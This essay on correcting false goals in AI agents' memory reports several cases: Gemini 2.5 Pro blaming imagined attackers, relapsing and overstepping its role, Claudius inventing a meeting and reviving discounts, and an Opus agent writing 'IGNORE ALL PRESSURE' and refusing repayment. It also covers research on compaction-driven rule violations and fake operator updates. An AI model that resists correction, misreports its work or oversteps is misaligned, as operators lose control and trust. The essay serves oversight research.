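If the operator only tells the agent that the cap is gone, it will probably agree and may fix the import straight away. But the correction lasts only if the agent records it. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a coding session in which Claude merged a change without waiting for the tests. Claude apologised, but when Meiklejohn asked, it didn't remember what had happened the last time it did that.

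The wording of the correction may matter too. In the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, summaries lost more than a third of users' instructions about how to work, compared with 6% of those about what to build. "Stop limiting the requests" is an instruction about how to work. A message like "We have had a paid account with no cap since 10 March, so make the import run at full speed" may last longer, because it includes a fact and describes the result the operator wants. This is a guess based on the study's categories, since Salle and colleagues didn't test whether rewording an instruction helps it last.

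Deleting the line has a different weakness. The agent doesn't find out that anyone corrected it, so it may infer the cap again from the lesson, the logs or the queue's settings.

A fuller correction would take the operator through these steps:

1. Pause the agent and any scheduled consolidation, so that it doesn't write new notes from the old ones during the repair.
2. Replace the live entry with what is true now, including the date, the source and the reason for the earlier errors.
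3. Review the entries written since 3 March that concern this supplier, and rewrite or retire those that assume a cap.
4. Label the logs from 10 March onwards.
5. Remove the queue's speed limit, but keep the queue if it still protects the nightly backup.
6. Write to the sales team and correct the second agent's notes.

Correcting one false sentence this way could take an hour or more. That would be excessive for a wrong file path, but not for a false goal that the agent has worked on for two weeks.

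### Gemini in the AI Village

The AI Village, a public experiment run by the charity AI Digest, has tried to correct the same agent several times. More than 15 agents, each with its own computer, share group chats and work on goals the staff set. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the system prompts each agent to add to its memory every 40 actions. The agent then starts a new session with that memory, and rewrites it when it gets too long. The memory carries over from one goal to the next.

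Gemini 2.5 Pro joined the Village in April 2025. It often misclicks, and has tended to attribute the results to software faults or attacks. Kozobarich and Horwitz report in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that in December 2025 the Village's director told the agents that their problems were mainly user error. Gemini accepted this and wrote in its memory that its list of named failures was "born from my own mistakes". But during a later chess tournament it complained of "game-breaking bugs" and withdrew when staff told it to do its best with workarounds.

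By late May 2026, according to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro was reporting attacks on its file system. It also wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an intelligent adversary. On 22 June the staff asked all the other agents to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes how the agents persuaded Gemini to test its belief that the adversary was blocking its network. Gemini tried a download and simulated a software installation. Both worked, and it retracted the theory that afternoon. It had apparently spent weeks believing in the adversary without trying either test.

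AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the full correction was in Gemini's memory at the end of the day and still there a week later. Gemini also resumed pursuing its assigned goals, though no more successfully than before. The staff observed that "everything is now a bug" instead of a delusion.

AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, which covers events up to November, says the retraction "didn't hold for long". That month Gemini reported that the search and filters in a group project were "completely broken", then admitted that its testing was flawed. Another agent ordered it several times to stop overstepping its role. Each time it promised to stop, and then acted on a go-ahead meant for someone else.

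Gemini accepted the correction and recorded it, but later relapsed. Its notes may not have caused the relapse. AI Digest's page on the agent displays the opening of its memory, which in November mentioned failures of its graphical interface but no adversary. Gemini was still having trouble with its computer, and the same model could have explained these failures in the same way again without an old note to prompt it. If so, reducing the misclicks would help more than correcting the notes. The staff already give Gemini agents a special instruction to look up an item's position on the screen before clicking on it.

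The mistake also spread beyond Gemini's memory. When AI Village described the recovery, readers could still try a simulation Gemini had built of its hostile environment. Kozobarich and Horwitz saw the Claude agents gradually adopt the Gemini agents' beliefs about bugs and stop attempting tasks they could have done. Correcting Gemini would not automatically change the Claude agents' beliefs.

This case involves one old model in an unusual setting, and AI Digest's summaries of the events, written by Claude models, carry a warning that they may be inaccurate. But the case is a good reason not to trust a correction just because it is still in the agent's memory a week later.

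### Discounts at an office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a quicker relapse. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and kept notes on the business. An employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff because they made up about 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

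Anthropic says memory was a substantial challenge in this version of the experiment, but it also suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Customers kept asking for discounts, so the relapse could have happened even with perfect notes.

The shop did better in its second phase, described in a December 2025 follow-up to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic used newer models, always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and prompted it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers these required checks among the most effective changes. But their separate effect is unclear, because Anthropic made several changes at once and the staff were also getting tired of haggling.

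Anthropic also had another agent, Seymour Cash, manage Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. A second agent is a weak safeguard if it is likely to make the same mistake as the first, and Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, much like the critic in the Pokémon run.

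### Who can change a goal

An operator's correction should count for more than the agent's own notes, but once both are in a memory file, the agent may not be able to tell them apart. When the Village's director told Gemini 3 Pro that it was misinterpreting its own mistakes as bugs, Gemini reasonably asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs, and the volunteer found none. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that Gemini then recorded the episode as its own successful investigation and left the director out. The note's conclusion was right, but it didn't show that the correction came from someone with authority.

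Claudius made the reverse mistake. For about a day it claimed to be a person and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering products. Its notes then described a meeting at which Anthropic's security team said someone had modified it to believe this as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, but after giving this explanation to staff, Claudius went back to normal. The invented message happened to end a false belief, but an equally convincing note could have contained a harmful instruction.

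Both cases support keeping the assigned goal somewhere the agent can read but not rewrite, such as the system prompt or a read-only file. The agent would keep its own goals in a separate list that it can edit, with a reason beside each one, and treat them all as provisional. A bad summary then couldn't change an assigned goal such as "Finish the report before 6 a.m.," and the agent would drop a goal of its own, such as "build a queue," once the reasons for it no longer applied.

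*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides some direct evidence that where a rule is placed matters. Chen gave agents a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, compacted the context, and then requested something the rule forbade. In tests on three models, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule came in a user's message, 45 points when it was a memory entry, and 33 points when it arrived in a tool's output. The rate did not increase when the rule was in the system message, which compaction left intact.

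Protecting a goal doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue it. The AI Village puts a reminder of the current goal in every agent's system prompt, and Gemini still spent much of its time documenting attacks. Protection keeps the right goal available, but someone or something still has to check the agent's behaviour against it.

Protection can also preserve a bad assignment. Suppose the sales team now starts work later, doesn't need the report until 9 a.m., and would like it to include late orders. The agent may learn this first because it reads the project chat. If it can't change "before 6 a.m.", it will keep leaving out the late orders to meet a deadline that nobody needs. An assignment could also be badly worded from the start. For example, an agent could technically meet this one by producing an empty report on time.

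The reply is that the operator can still change the assignment, and the agent can propose a new wording. This seems right to me, but it relies on someone reading the proposals.

 

An operator who changes an agent's assignment should announce it, because in the goal reversal test some models kept pursuing their old goal after a silent change to the system prompt. The operator should also mark the old goal as closed in the agent's notes. When AI Village staff set a new goal in May 2026, they told the agents they could record the previous one as done.

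Write access is also useful when an agent's notes tell it to ignore the people trying to correct it. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, an account by the outside observer floomf2653, describes a Village agent running Claude Opus 4.6 that had taken out a loan on a prediction market site. On 6 August 2026, the agent was considering selling at a loss to repay the loan. Then someone broke into its account, and another agent began calling users' requests for repayment a "pressure campaign". Opus already had a line in its memory about ignoring spam, which it rewrote as "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". The next day it refused to repay the loan even if someone gave it the full amount.

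The observer believes this line made later arguments useless. That is plausible but unproven, since Opus also said repayment would contradict its goal. Either way, an operator with write access could remove such a line without first persuading the agent.

The software also has to establish who the operator is, because an agent can get this wrong. In Project Vend's second phase, after a vote on a name for the new CEO, Claudius announced that an employee had been elected CEO, and the people running the project had to take back control. In Chen's tests, a fake operator update in the recent conversation led agents to break a protected rule 17% of the time. Labelling the rule as one that no conversation could override only reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that operators need a separate channel that text in the context can't imitate.

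### When correct rules disappear

Most of this report concerns notes that last too long, but correct rules can also vanish too soon. In Chen's main experiment, with seven models, no agent broke a rule that was still in its full context. After one compaction, agents broke the rules in 30% of cases. All of these violations occurred where a model acting as judge found that the summary had lost the rule, and agents broke the rule in 38% of such cases. Violations rose to 78% after four rounds of compaction.

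These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Chen forced the summaries to be short. When the limit was raised from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%. In the real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that 81% of users' instructions survived the next compaction.

Asking an agent to keep rules in its summaries doesn't ensure that it will. In Salle and colleagues' programming tests, the summary prompt explicitly requested constraints that should persist, yet GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules against cheating, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The omissions don't explain the cheating, though, because it began before the first compaction.

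An agent can also lose track of its own rules. Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, also runs a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna. HRKatha (2026) reports that Luna wrote a staff attendance policy and later lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna issued warnings for months and needed a reminder of its own rules before it acted on the employee's contract.

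Making notes easier to revise could worsen this problem. Obeying a rule usually leaves no evidence that the rule was useful. An agent that follows a rule against touching the billing tables has no record of the damage it avoided, while the rule may visibly slow it down. A system that retires entries when they stop helping could therefore retire the rules the operator cares about.

Correct notes also usually outnumber false ones. Suppose a store has 100 entries, of which five are false, and a review removes 80% of the false entries and only 5% of the correct ones. It removes

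$$0.8 \times 5 = 4 \text{ false entries} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.05 \times 95 = 4.75 \text{ correct ones.}$$

The figures are invented, but they show how a fairly accurate review could do more harm than good if the correct entries include important rules.

So the agent should be able to revise its guesses, lessons and recorded goals easily, but only the operator should be able to remove the operator's rules. Chen tested a version of this called Constraint Pinning, which puts the exact text of each rule back into the context after every compaction. It used about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in the main experiment. The agents still completed 99% of similar requests that the rules allowed, so pinning didn't make them too cautious. But it would preserve a false rule just as well, so an agent shouldn't be able to pin its own conclusions, such as "at most 100 requests a minute."

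Software can enforce some rules. On a day in May when the Village's goal was to improve the agents' memory, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that it had sent duplicate feedback despite a note telling it to check first. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". An agent running GPT-5.5 then wrote a script that blocks duplicate messages.

 

### Inspecting and undoing changes in current products

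Anthropic's memory for managed agents has most of the controls an operator would need over the notes themselves. A company can give its agents read-only access to one store and let them write to another, which would suit keeping assigned goals separate from recorded ones. Anthropic says an audit log shows which agent and session each memory came from, and that developers can export memories, edit them through the API, roll back to an earlier version or redact content from the history.

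Anthropic's *Versions de mémoire* explains that every change to a memory adds a version, that versions remain after the memory is deleted, and that only redaction can alter them. The system keeps each version for at least a set period, unless someone deletes the whole store. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* gives commands for listing, retrieving and redacting versions, each of which identifies who made the change. An operator correcting a false goal should usually leave the history unredacted, because it shows when the goal entered the notes and what the agent wrote afterwards.

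In the sales report example, the operator could use the log to list everything the agent wrote after 3 March. That narrows the search, but the log shows only which session produced an entry, not which earlier entry it relied on. Rolling everything back to 2 March would remove the cap and the entries based on it, along with two weeks of useful notes. Neither a rollback nor a deletion in the memory store would change the queue's settings or recall the email.

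Cloudflare's agent memory service handles some corrections automatically. According to *How Agent Memory works*, the service treats goals and knowledge about tools as facts. When a newer fact replaces an older one on the same topic, the service keeps the old version but returns the latest in searches. Events, such as completed actions, accumulate. "The supplier has no cap" should therefore replace the old claim if the service recognises that they share a topic. But the record of each slow import would remain as an event, and the agent could still infer the old claim from it.

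### A check after the correction

An operator can test whether a correction worked by giving the agent pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair it should change course, and in the other it should carry on as before. This check is an inference from the evidence on relapse, lost rules and excessive retraction, and not an established procedure. For the sales report agent, the pairs might be:

| Should change course | Should stay on course |
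|---|---|
| Import this supplier's new price list. The agent should run it at full speed. | Import data from another supplier whose published terms set a cap. The agent should respect the cap. |
| Get tonight's sales report out on time. The agent should remove the speed limit. | Schedule the import on a night when the backup runs. The agent should still keep the two apart. |

The tasks shouldn't mention the correction, and the operator should judge the agent by the requests it sends, because an agent can say that the cap is gone and still run a slow import. If it fails the tasks on the left, the old belief is still affecting it, while failing those on the right means it has given up too much.

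The operator should run the pairs in a fresh context, then again after perhaps one, five and ten memory updates, with ordinary work in between. Gemini's correction was still in its memory after a week, so a single early check could have passed. The tests should use a copy of the memory store and a safe copy of the import system. Otherwise, the agent may write notes about the tests or disrupt real work.

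One success proves little. If the agent still makes the mistake with probability $p$ on each independent run, the chance of seeing no mistakes in $n$ runs is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With a 10% failure rate, ten runs would miss the problem 35% of the time, and getting that below 5% would take 29 runs. An operator might reasonably do 29 runs for an agent that handles payments but only a few for one that formats reports.

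The operator could also run the same tasks with an agent whose notes never contained the cap. If only the corrected agent fails, some trace of the old belief probably remains in its notes, logs or files. If both fail, editing the notes again is unlikely to help, and the operator should look for the cause in the model, its instructions or its tools.
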